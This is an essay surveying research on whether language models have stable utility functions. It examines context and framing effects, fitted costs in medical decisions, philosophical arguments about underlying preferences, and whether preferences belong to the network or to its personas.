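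Language models that choose in different ways can produce the same average. Suppose three models each choose the train 57.5% of the time. The first chooses it 80% of the time for blogs and 35% for business trips. The second has no preference but a slight tendency to type the train's label, so its rate is 57.5% whatever the task. The third always chooses the train when the prompt lists it first, and 15% of the time when it comes second. A single function fitted to the pooled answers would give all three the same utilities. But to predict their next answers, we would need to know the task for the first model and the order of the options for the third.

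Ghafouri and colleagues looked for all three sources of variability in ratings of chatbot responses. In 44 cases, the same person rated an identical exchange twice and gave scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. The researchers classified 25 of these as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artefacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. One person gave a chatbot's ordinary reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another gave 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model, perhaps because such an answer can seem either balanced or evasive.

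These categories are useful, but the boundaries between them aren't sharp and depend heavily on the researchers' judgement. They count the greeting as a non-attitude because they think it gives people no basis for a preference. They treat sensitivity to surface wording as a sign of constructed preference in one experiment, but as a separate problem in their discussion of random utility.

A statistician might try to handle all this by adding more noise terms to the model. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that this is possible, but argue that each source needs its own remedy. Developers should leave out non-attitudes, ask better questions about constructed preferences and repair faulty questionnaires. They also found that inconsistency had a direction. In a second dataset, less consistent raters scored prompts about 13 points less harmful on average than more consistent ones, which noise that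 averages out to zero wouldn't explain. (Part of the difference could have a duller cause, since people who rate nearly everything as very harmful have less room to vary.)

### How many numbers each model needs

The experiment in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, which used 50 outcomes in five contexts, shows how much a utility function can simplify the data. Fifty outcomes make 1,225 pairs, so five contexts give 6,125 choice rates. Someone could predict repeated answers from a table of these rates without using a utility function.

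| Model | Numbers to estimate | Compared with the full table of rates |
|---|---|---|
| One utility function | 49 | 0.8% |
| One function plus a framing bonus for each outcome | 99 | 1.6% |
| A separate function for each context | 245 | 4.0% |
| Six attribute weights for each context | 30 | 0.5% |
| Every rate stored separately | 6,125 | 100% |

Only the differences between utilities affect the choices, so we can set one utility to zero, and one function needs 49 numbers rather than 50. These counts leave out the noise level of each outcome. The framing model also needs a list of the outcomes that each context favours.

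Five separate functions, one for each context, still use only one number for every 25 rates. A utility function can therefore be useful within each context even if no single function covers all five. Zhou and Ackerman fitted functions within one question format, and these predicted about 94% of the choices left out of the fitting, so this kind of compression can keep most of the information.

The five functions also produce very similar rankings, with an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts. For Llama 3.3 70B, outcomes about money and world events moved an average of only half a place between contexts. A shared function with adjustments for the outcomes that move most might predict almost as well as five functions, with far fewer numbers.

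The model has only 30 attribute weights, but it also needs a score for every outcome on every attribute. Hotel rooms have known prices and floors, but for outcomes like a nuclear war or a cure for Alzheimer's disease, someone has to supply 300 scores. If researchers estimate these scores from the choices themselves, the model has no advantage over five separate utility functions. Six attributes can reproduce any five functions exactly, because five of the attributes can each copy the utilities from one context.

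A model based on attribute weights also has a utility function within any one context, because each option's weighted scores add up to a single utility, as they did for the train and the flight. The model is better understood as an explanation of where the utilities come from.

Using a separate utility function for each context may still be too simple, because it assumes a single ranking plus noise within each context. The intransitive choices that Chawla and colleagues found are evidence against that assumption. They propose a mixture instead, in which the model draws one of several rankings at random for each answer. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) likewise distinguishes a chooser who has one ranking and makes errors from a chooser who has several rankings and switches between them from one judgement to the next.

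Each extra ranking of 50 outcomes adds 49 utilities and a weight to estimate, so a mixture is justified only if it predicts better. Chawla and colleagues report that their mixture predicted left-out answers better than a single ranking did. On the car dilemmas, the effective number of rankings reached a high of 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B, compared with 2.6 for a large set of human answers. The 4.9 figure is uncertain because, in tests on artificial data, their method reliably recovered up to four rankings but not five.

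### A utility function that fits anything

Someone who wants to keep a single utility function can always let utility depend on the context as well as the option. The function then has one value for "train, in a travel blog" and another for "train, on a business trip", so it is in effect a separate function for each context. It fits the rates of 80% and 35% exactly, and it would have fitted 10% and 90% just as well.

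If the context includes the other option on offer, a utility function can fit even Alice's circular choices among chocolate, apple and banana, as long as chocolate's utility is high beside an apple and low beside a banana. Such a function needs a separate number for each of the 6,125 rates, so it only repeats the table. It is true that Alice has a utility function of this kind, but we can't predict her choices from that.

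The constructed-preference view has the same weakness. If the weights can take any value in any context, we can explain any change in choice afterwards by saying the weights changed. Both views need a restriction that rules out some possible answers.

Cheung and Masatlioglu's framing model has a utility function. A label can raise the utility of the product that carries it, but can't affect the utility of any other product. Suppose shoppers choose product A 70% of the time when nothing has a label, 45% when only B or only C has one, and 10% when both do. The model rules out these figures, even though they look like what we would expect from people who are drawn to labels.

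Any shopper who gives up A when both B and C have labels must like labelled B or labelled C more than A, and would therefore give up A if that product alone had a label. A loses 25% of all shoppers when only B is labelled and 25% when only C is labelled, so it can lose at most 50% when both are. In the example it loses 60%, which no mixture of tastes can produce if labels work as the model assumes.

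The same mathematics applies to repeated answers from one chooser, so researchers could run this test on a language model by adding labels to hotel rooms or flights. The test is harder to apply to writing tasks because a Reddit post doesn't label any outcome. Researchers would have to say in advance which outcomes the post favours. If they let every context add its own bonus to every outcome, they would again be fitting a separate utility function for each context.

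*Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov, 2026) tests a restriction on attribute weights taken from a theory of human choice by Pedro Bordalo and colleagues. In that theory, people first decide what kind of problem they face and then pay more attention to the attributes that matter for it. For example, people choosing jam will attend more to quality if they think of it as a treat and more to price if they think of it as a staple.

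Sun and colleagues asked 12 language models to choose between standard and premium versions of 100 kinds of product. Some prompts first gave a cue suggesting either pleasure, such as having earned a small reward, or practicality, such as making an ordinary purchase. Every model chose the premium version more often after the pleasure cues, and the average model was more than twice as likely to do so.

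They then varied price and quality separately for the ten models whose logits they could read. The theory predicts that pleasure cues make a chooser less sensitive to price and more sensitive to quality. Both changes occurred in only 26% of the combinations of model and cue. In 12%, both went the wrong way, and in the remaining 62% only one went as predicted. If the two directions were random and independent, we would expect both predictions to hold 25% of the time, so the theory did little better than chance.

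Other parts of the theory did better. When the prompt contained eight earlier shopping problems, the models chose the premium version 49% of the time if all eight had practical cues and 74% if all eight had pleasure cues. Cues also had the largest effect when the model was nearly undecided without one. This held for the gap in logits too, which counts against a simple framing model that gives every premium product the same bonus.

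Every model preferred lower prices and higher quality under both kinds of cue. On average, doubling the ratio of the premium price to the standard price lowered the premium version's share by 15 percentage points, and doubling the ratio of the quality scores raised it by 44. A function of price and quality therefore seems useful within each context, but we can't yet predict how a new cue will change its weights.

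### Predicting choices in a new context

A stricter test is to fit a model to choices in some contexts and use it to predict choices in a new one. A single utility function predicts that preferences will stay the same. If the function can differ in any way between contexts, it gives no prediction for the new one. A model based on attribute weights can give a prediction, but only if we can work out the weights for the new context beforehand.

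Research on people suggests that utility functions are most useful when the options change. *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (2022) compared two theories of risky choice with two machine-learning algorithms that have no built-in theory of preference. All four predicted the guaranteed sum that a person would consider as good as a lottery. The algorithms predicted better than the theories within a domain but worse when carried over to another, according to the later review *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025).

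The algorithms were at a disadvantage when the new domain had different lotteries, but all the methods did about equally well when the lotteries were the same. This makes sense, because an algorithm that has learned about particular lotteries may have learned little that applies to unfamiliar ones, while a utility function gives a rule for combining prizes and probabilities. We may not need the utility function to predict answers to questions that resemble earlier ones.

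Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, applied a similar test to language models in three games: a public goods game, where players can contribute to a shared pot; a game where the group must avoid a collective loss; and a game about a shared resource. They described the outcomes of all three games by the same four features: the player's own payoff, other players' payoffs, inequality and the environment.

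Their model combines a utility function over these outcomes with several ways of choosing badly, such as looking only one round ahead or repeating the previous move. A player who takes too much from a shared resource may be selfish or may have failed to plan. If the model left out such mistakes, the fitted utility function could include preferences that are really the result of bad planning.

Models fitted in one game kept some predictive value in the others. Preferences estimated from 15 standard tests of the same concerns did not consistently predict behaviour in the games. So some structure carries over between contexts, but a good fit to the tests isn't evidence that it does.

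Two things besides a model's own stable preferences could explain the transfer between games. Abels and colleagues told the language models to act as people with one of 24 sets of priorities, so some of the consistency may come from instructions that stayed the same across games. They carried over the estimated mistakes along with the utilities, and a habit such as repeating the previous move could help predict choices in any of the games.

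A model's activations also suggest that its preferences share some structure across contexts. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) trained a probe on a model's activations under its default persona, then used it to predict the utilities fitted to other personas. If the probe had learned only the default persona's ranking, its predictions should have been about as good as the correlation between the two rankings. They were better for every pairing of seven personas. The personas therefore seem to represent preferences in partly the same way, even where their rankings differ. The overlap was incomplete, and the probe still requires activations from the new persona, so it can't predict that persona's choices from the default ranking alone.

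### Costs fitted to medical decisions

In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested whether fitted preferences could predict the effect of changing a prompt. They gave language models descriptions of patients who might have heart disease, diabetes or one of two childhood conditions. They asked the models for the probability that the patient had the condition and, in a separate call, whether to diagnose it, rule it out or defer.

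The researchers then looked for the penalties that best explained the decisions. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a false alarm, 4 for a missed illness and 0.6 for deferring. If the probability of illness is 10%, the expected penalty is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for diagnosing it and 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 for ruling it out, so ruling it out is best. At 20%, both have an expected penalty of 0.8, so deferring is best. At 50%, diagnosing is best, with an expected penalty of 0.5. Yamin and colleagues combined this rule with the same kind of noise that Buchanan and Foster used for portfolios.

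The table shows how often the models' decisions matched the best decision under different sets of costs. In the last column, the prompt also included the model's own earlier estimate of the probability, and the researchers fitted the costs again.

| Model | Costs the model said it would use | Costs fitted to its decisions | Costs fitted again with its own estimate in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
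| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 100.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 94.5% |

The fitted costs described the decisions better than the models' own accounts did, but they had an advantage because the researchers had fitted them to those same decisions. Some decisions were also easy to match, because with the plain prompt, models deferred almost every time in some settings. A cost function under which deferring is always best would have done well there.

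Predicting choices after the prompt changes is harder. In one test, Yamin and colleagues told the models which costs to use. They calculated how much each model's decisions should improve if it replaced its fitted costs with the new ones and kept its probability estimates. The predicted and actual improvements had a correlation of 0.56, so the fitted costs had some predictive value. The correlation rose to 0.91 when the researchers used costs fitted to the decisions made after the instruction, but this was no longer a prediction because it relied on the decisions themselves.

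In the other test, the researchers gave the models the correct probability of illness. A model with stable costs should have applied the same costs to this probability. The improvements predicted on this assumption had a correlation of −0.26 with the actual ones, so larger predicted improvements had a weak tendency to go with smaller actual ones. When the researchers refitted the costs, the correlation rose to 0.75.

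When the prompt included a probability, models acted as if deferring had a higher cost. The costs implied by their decisions also changed substantially when the probability was the model's own estimate, which should have given it no new information. The models may have taken the number as a sign that the user wanted a verdict, or they may not have been using their own estimates when the prompt didn't show them. In either case, a separate cost function for each kind of prompt describes the decisions fairly well, but the function fitted to the plain prompt couldn't predict the models' decisions once the prompt included a probability.

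## Whether an underlying utility function is a confused idea

If a cost function fitted to one kind of prompt can't predict a model's decisions under another, it is the wrong function for the second prompt. A better function could still underlie both sets of decisions, and many researchers are looking for something like it. Buchanan and Foster, for example, ask which latent preferences govern language models' choices and what utility function, if any, a model has.

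A search for a model's underlying utility function could fail because the model doesn't have one, or because the question makes no sense. If a kayak weighs 20 kilos, the claim that it weighs 90 is false, but the claim that it weighs more than Tuesday is confused, because nothing we could find out about kayaks would make it true. Whether the idea of an underlying utility function is confused depends on what the phrase refers to, and people use it for quite different things.

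### The inner rational agent

The strongest argument that an underlying utility function is a confused idea comes from a dispute about human welfare. Economists who find that people's choices depend on framing often try to remove the framing effects and recover the underlying preferences. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that there may be no underlying preferences to recover.

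One example is the gap between the price at which owners of a mug would sell it and the amount of money other people would accept instead of a mug. In one experiment, the medians were $7.12 and $3.12. Owning a mug for a few minutes hardly seems a good reason to value it twice as much, but we can't tell from this which price is mistaken.

Their argument runs as follows:

1. People's choices change with things that seem irrelevant to their interests, such as where a cake stands on a cafeteria counter.
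2. Economists treat such changes as errors, and look for the ranking a person would reveal with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control.
3. That ranking is only useful if it covers every pair of options and stays the same under every framing.
4. So they must assume that error-free reasoning would lead each person to such a ranking.
5. Neither psychology nor the theory of rational choice gives a reason to believe this.

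Infante and colleagues conclude that the "true" preferences belong to an imaginary, perfectly rational agent inside a psychological shell that distorts its decisions. Economists who rely on this inner rational agent never explain how it reasons.

The last step needs the most defence, and they defend it with a thought experiment. Joe takes whichever of cake and fruit is at the front of the counter. SuperReasoner has Joe's tastes, but also has Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. He knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake. He still has to weigh health against enjoyment, and the facts he knows may not determine how. If they don't, he breaks no rule of reasoning by taking whichever is in front. He could adopt a fixed ranking to be consistent, but we couldn't say that Joe had that ranking all along.

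Infante and colleagues accept that the argument has limits. When someone buys electricity from one supplier and could have had the same electricity for less from another, it is reasonable to call the choice a mistake. Price gives a ranking of the two options that doesn't depend on anyone's judgement, whereas there is no such ranking for cake and fruit.

Careful thought can also make preferences consistent without uncovering ones that already existed, as it did for Leonard Savage, one of the founders of modern decision theory. At first, he preferred 500,000 dollars for certain to a gamble with a 10% chance of 2.5 million, an 89% chance of 500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. He also preferred a 10% chance of 2.5 million to an 11% chance of 500,000. Let the utilities of nothing, 500,000 dollars and 2.5 million be 0, u and v. His first choice requires u > 0.1v + 0.89u, which simplifies to 0.11u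 > 0.1v. His second requires 0.1v > 0.11u, so no utility function allows both.

Savage then asked himself whether he would give up a gift of $500,000 for a 10-to-1 chance of winning $2.5 million. He wouldn't, so he reversed his second choice and said he had corrected an error. Infante and colleagues reply that he had simply added a third preference and used it to settle the conflict between his first two choices, because he felt surer of it. Another line of reflection might have led him to reverse the first choice instead.

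### No prompt without a context

The argument is harder to answer for a language model than for Joe. We have some idea of how to remove the distortions from Joe's choice, since we could let him rest and give him the facts. Removing the news article or the Reddit post from a model's prompt doesn't clearly do the same, because the bare question is another context with effects of its own.

The order of the options raises the same problem on a smaller scale. A written question has to put one option first, so nobody can observe what a model would choose if neither came first. When Buchanan and Foster subtract the position effect, they calculate what the two orders have in common. Infante and colleagues would call this regularisation, or tidying data to fit a theory. They compare it to mapping unemployment with a theory that gives every job seeker one home. The researcher has to assign a single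 address to people who have two or none, but nobody thinks this reveals where they really live. Infante and colleagues don't object to regularisation as long as the researcher doesn't claim to have discovered a hidden preference.

The preferences a model expresses after reasoning aren't necessarily its true ones, though a defender of an underlying utility function could say they are. Economists make a similar claim when they identify the inner agent with slow, deliberate thinking. Infante and colleagues answer that deliberate thinking evolved later than automatic thinking and seems mainly to support it, so we shouldn't assume that it can produce a complete ranking alone. The two are even harder to separate in a language model, because the same weights produce the reasoning and the quick answer. Reasoning also strengthened the position effect in some of Buchanan and Foster's small models,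 so it doesn't remove every distortion.

Even if a model did have an inner ranking, its choices might not reveal it. For example, the model that favours the train by 1.39 logits when it writes a travel blog favours the flight by 0.62 when it plans a business trip. Many different combinations of a true preference and two distortions, one for each context, would produce these figures.

| True advantage of the train | Distortion from the blog | Distortion from the business trip |
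|---|---|---|
| 1.39 | 0 | −2.01 |
| −0.62 | +2.01 | 0 |
| 0.39 | +1.00 | −1.01 |

Every row fits the choices exactly, but the model really prefers the train in the top row and the flight in the middle row.

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe a more extreme version of this problem, which Armstrong and Mindermann raised in 2018 about inferring what people want. Many AI researchers assume that people choose an option c with a probability proportional to

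exp(β × expected utility of c)

When β is 0, choices are random, and as β grows, people pick the best option more reliably. If a kayak has a utility of 1, a mug has 0 and β is 1.15, the chooser takes the kayak 76% of the time. The probability is also 76% if the kayak's utility is −1 and β is −1.15, but that chooser prefers the mug and tends to pick whatever it likes less. Nobody believes that people behave this way, but we can't rule it out from the choices alone, even with a general preference for simple explanations.

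*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification by separating procedural rationality, which concerns how someone reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether their attitudes fit together. It argues that the structural notion makes sense of purified preferences without an inner agent. This answers the complaint about an imaginary reasoner, but coherence alone can't establish which row of the table is right, because every row gives the model a coherent preference.

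### A utility function as a summary of choices

Many economists would say they have only ever used "utility function" in a behaviourist sense, as a compact description of what someone chooses rather than something hidden. A representation theorem justifies this usage. Andrews describes such a theorem as a proof that behaviour satisfies certain axioms if and only if some objective, such as a utility function, can explain it. Saying that Alice has a utility function then just means that her choices satisfy the axioms.

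Jessica Hullman's *A decision theorist walks into a seminar* (2026), a post on Andrew Gelman's statistics blog, satirises what happens when someone uses this vocabulary for language models. It recounts a talk that she says she overheard, "more or less", in which the speaker wants to infer a model's utility function from its beliefs and decisions in medical cases. The audience objects to "beliefs", then to each of the speaker's replacements, "subjective distributions", "risk representations" and "pseudo-probability representations". Time runs out just as the speaker begins to present the results. There is real research of this kind. *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses diagnosis problems to study whether models have coherent beliefs and stable preferences.

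The speaker's best reply is that people fail the same tests. People's reported beliefs also depend on how researchers ask for them, often break the rules of probability and don't always explain their decisions. This is a good answer to anyone who denies that models have beliefs just because their answers are inconsistent, but it is a weaker defence of utility functions. The gambling experiments led Slovic to doubt that people maximise a single utility function, so treating people and models alike could mean that neither has one.

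In the comments, Hullman says she wasn't suggesting that researchers should casually attribute beliefs to language models. She thinks the speaker faced a dilemma, because "belief" is the usual term in decision theory for the probabilities an agent reports. One commenter compares the research to John Rust's 1987 study of Harold Zurcher, who decided when to replace bus engines. An economist can work out a rule that fits Zurcher's decisions without talking to him.

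If a utility function is only a summary of choices, the idea isn't confused. We can test the claim that a model has one by looking at its choices, and the claim is false if they break the axioms. But the word "underlying" adds nothing to this idea. Infante and colleagues say that expected utility theory approximates the choices people make, not the reasoning that leads to them. Likewise, a summary of GPT-4o's forced choices doesn't tell us what produced them. *Utility Engineering* claims more than a summary when it describes models as actively using their emergent utility functions, because a model can't use a summary that exists only in a researcher's analysis.

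### A state inside the model

Mentalists hold that a preference is a real state of mind that helps to cause choices. The philosopher Daniel Hausman, whose account Infante and colleagues examine at length, says that Jill prefers one thing to another if she ranks it higher after considering everything she thinks relevant. Preferences in this sense are more like judgements than feelings. Hausman doesn't claim that sound reasoning always produces a complete ranking, so Jill may have no preference between cake and fruit. In *'On the Econ within'*, their reply to his comments, Infante and colleagues acknowledge that he doesn't fully endorse the approach they attack.

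It is unclear what it would mean for a language model to consider everything it thinks relevant. A less demanding mentalist claim is that something in the model's activations represents how good each option is and that this representation drives its choices. Dung and Thormann (2026) use "inflationists" for philosophers who think mental states play a key role in explaining language models' success. An inflationist could accept that models represent value in this way without saying that they feel anything.

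The probes in *Utility Engineering* predict a model's choices from its activations, but don't show that the activations cause those choices. Leng (2026) reports causal evidence in *Latent Neural Coupling of Risk and Time Preferences in LLMs*. Several models encode their attitude to risk along roughly one direction in their activations, she finds, and shifting the activations along this direction changes a model from avoiding risk to seeking it across many lotteries. Cook and colleagues likewise used control vectors, which alter a model's activations as it runs, to shift models towards keeping more money for themselves.

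These results show that researchers can change a model's choices by intervening on its internals, but this isn't enough to show that the model has a stable value. Alcohol makes many people take more risks, but that doesn't show that each of them has a fixed level of risk aversion when sober. To count as a stable value, the representation would also have to stay the same when the context changes.

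A direct test could use the 50 outcomes and five contexts from *LLMs Contain Multitudes*. Researchers would find a representation of value in one context and check whether it assigns the same values in the other four. They would then swap the values of two outcomes, such as a cure for a disease and a large sum of money, and see whether the model's choices between them reverse in every context. If the values stayed the same while the model's ordinary choices varied, the model would have a stored ranking that it combines with something specific to the context. If the values changed with the context, the model would be constructing them. Either result would help us decide between the rows of the train table, which we can't do from choices alone.

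So the mentalist reading isn't confused either. It makes a claim about the inside of the network that may be false. Finding a representation of value wouldn't be enough to make the claim true, because a model can represent how much a kayak is worth to someone without being disposed to choose the kayak. In *Does ChatGPT have a mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) make a similar distinction, arguing that language models meet key conditions of several philosophical theories of representation, but that having beliefs and desires also requires the right dispositions to act.

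### The preferences that make sense of the behaviour

Like behaviourists, interpretationists look for preferences in behaviour, but they think the preferences they find are real. On their view, a system has whatever beliefs and desires best explain and predict what it does. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, point out that very simple creatures could have attitudes on this view, and that having them doesn't require consciousness or intelligence. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, uses the term "quasi-desires", which lets him discuss such states without deciding whether they are desires in the full sense.

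*Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (Keeling and Street, 2026) explains the idea with Daniel Dennett's notion of a real pattern. A pattern is real if it lets us describe the data more briefly than by recording every detail. In the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules, a shape called a glider moves diagonally across the grid. Saying where the glider is and where it is going is much quicker than listing the state of every cell at every moment. Mental states are real in this sense if attributing them gives efficient, accurate and robust predictions.

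A utility function fitted to one question format is efficient, since a few dozen numbers can stand in for thousands of choice rates. Robustness is harder to achieve, because an interpretationist has to make sense of everything the model does, including the quality of its writing when a donation depends on the result. The rankings that Zhou and Ackerman fitted to forced choices were almost no help in predicting that quality. A better interpretation might be that the model tries to do what the user seems to want and has some leanings when the user expresses no wish. The model would then have real preferences but no single utility function.

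Interpretationists also have to rule out the interpretation that a chooser always tends to pick the option that is worse by its own preferences. They can reject it because it makes poor sense of the chooser, but this relies on a standard of good sense that doesn't come from the choices. We have some basis for that standard with people, because we know a great deal about what they need and enjoy, but we know much less about what it would be sensible for a language model to want.

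### Preferences that don't fit on one scale

A chooser can have real preferences and behave sensibly without a utility function. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that human values may be incommensurable, meaning people have no common scale on which to weigh them. In their view, people construct preferences from reasons and values, and sometimes the reasons don't determine which option to prefer.

Suppose Alice compares careers by income and freedom. Medicine scores 5 for income and 2 for freedom, and music scores 2 and 5. She prefers one career to another only if it is at least as good on both counts and better on one, so she has no preference between medicine and music. If the two were tied, a small pay rise for doctors would make her prefer medicine. But a rise that lifts medicine's income score to 6 still leaves it worse than music on freedom, so she still has no preference. Giving each career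 a single number can't represent this, because music would have to equal medicine both before and after the rise, while medicine would need a higher number after the rise than before.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest representing such preferences with several scores per option, or with a partial ranking that leaves some pairs unranked. They also deny that rationality requires a utility function. A common argument for this requirement is that agents who choose inconsistently can become money pumps, meaning they can be led through a series of trades that loses them money. But Infante and colleagues note that an agent who refuses every trade can't lose money this way. Such an agent keeps whatever it starts with, so no preference ranking explains its behaviour.

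If a model's values leave two outcomes unranked, a utility function fitted to its forced choices will still give each one a number. Mahajan and colleagues let models answer "Depends", which may often have been the accurate answer.

### The network or the character

Preferences also have to belong to someone or something. In *Role play with large language models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) propose describing a chatbot's behaviour as role play, so that we can use everyday words like "wants" for the character without attributing to the network human traits that it lacks. On this view, saying "GPT-4o prefers the kayak" is loose, like saying that an actor wants to kill the king when we mean that Macbeth does.

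This would explain why the same model ranks outcomes so differently when it plays Bernie Sanders and when it plays Donald Trump. The two characters disagree, but each can be consistent. The explanation can't be tested, though, if every new task creates a new character. If a model chose the train in a travel blog and the flight for a business trip, we could attribute the choices to two characters, and no choices would ever count as evidence against stable preferences. A utility function with a separate value for every context has the same problem. We need a way to tell characters apart that doesn't depend on what they prefer.

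Chalmers argues that when we talk to a language model, we are talking to a virtual entity tied to the memory of a particular conversation, rather than to the abstract model or the hardware. *Utility Engineering* by default asks about 180,000 questions, each in a separate conversation. On this view, each question goes to a different entity, which lasts only long enough to answer it. No single entity ranks 500 outcomes, so the fitted utility function has to describe something the entities share.

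That could be a default character. Keeling and Street argue that if a doctor's replacement had identical memories and dispositions, the replacement would carry on the same psychological life, and that the same applies to two running copies of one model. They are replying to the philosopher Jonathan Birch, who thinks a lasting character is an illusion because data centres in different cities may process successive steps of one conversation. If Keeling and Street are right, asking 180,000 copies one question each may be a reasonable way to study their shared character. It could also be more like polling a very uniform population than interviewing one person.

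They think some characters have no mind of their own. In one of their examples, Roberta and Callum are playing Dungeons and Dragons, she as a ruthless queen and he as a subservient bard. We could predict much of the game by attributing desires to the queen and the bard. But they conclude that only the players have minds, because two minds explain the game more simply than four. They think conversations with language models are different, because the character emerges from the exchange between user and model, and we can't predict the conversation efficiently without attributing mental states to that character.

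The same comparison suggests how to tell whose preferences a fitted utility function describes. If one ranking in the network, together with the instructions about which persona to play, predicted every persona's choices, the network would be like Roberta, and we could attribute the preferences to it. If each persona needed its own ranking, the preferences would belong to the personas. The results from the probe that carried over from the default persona to others fall between these cases, because the personas partly shared a way of representing value but ranked the outcomes differently. GLM-4.5 Base, which had no training as an assistant, was the least consistent model on the ladders of improving outcomes. Assistant training may therefore create some of the coherence that researchers find, but this evidence comes from a single base model, which may just have been bad at answering questions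 in the required format.
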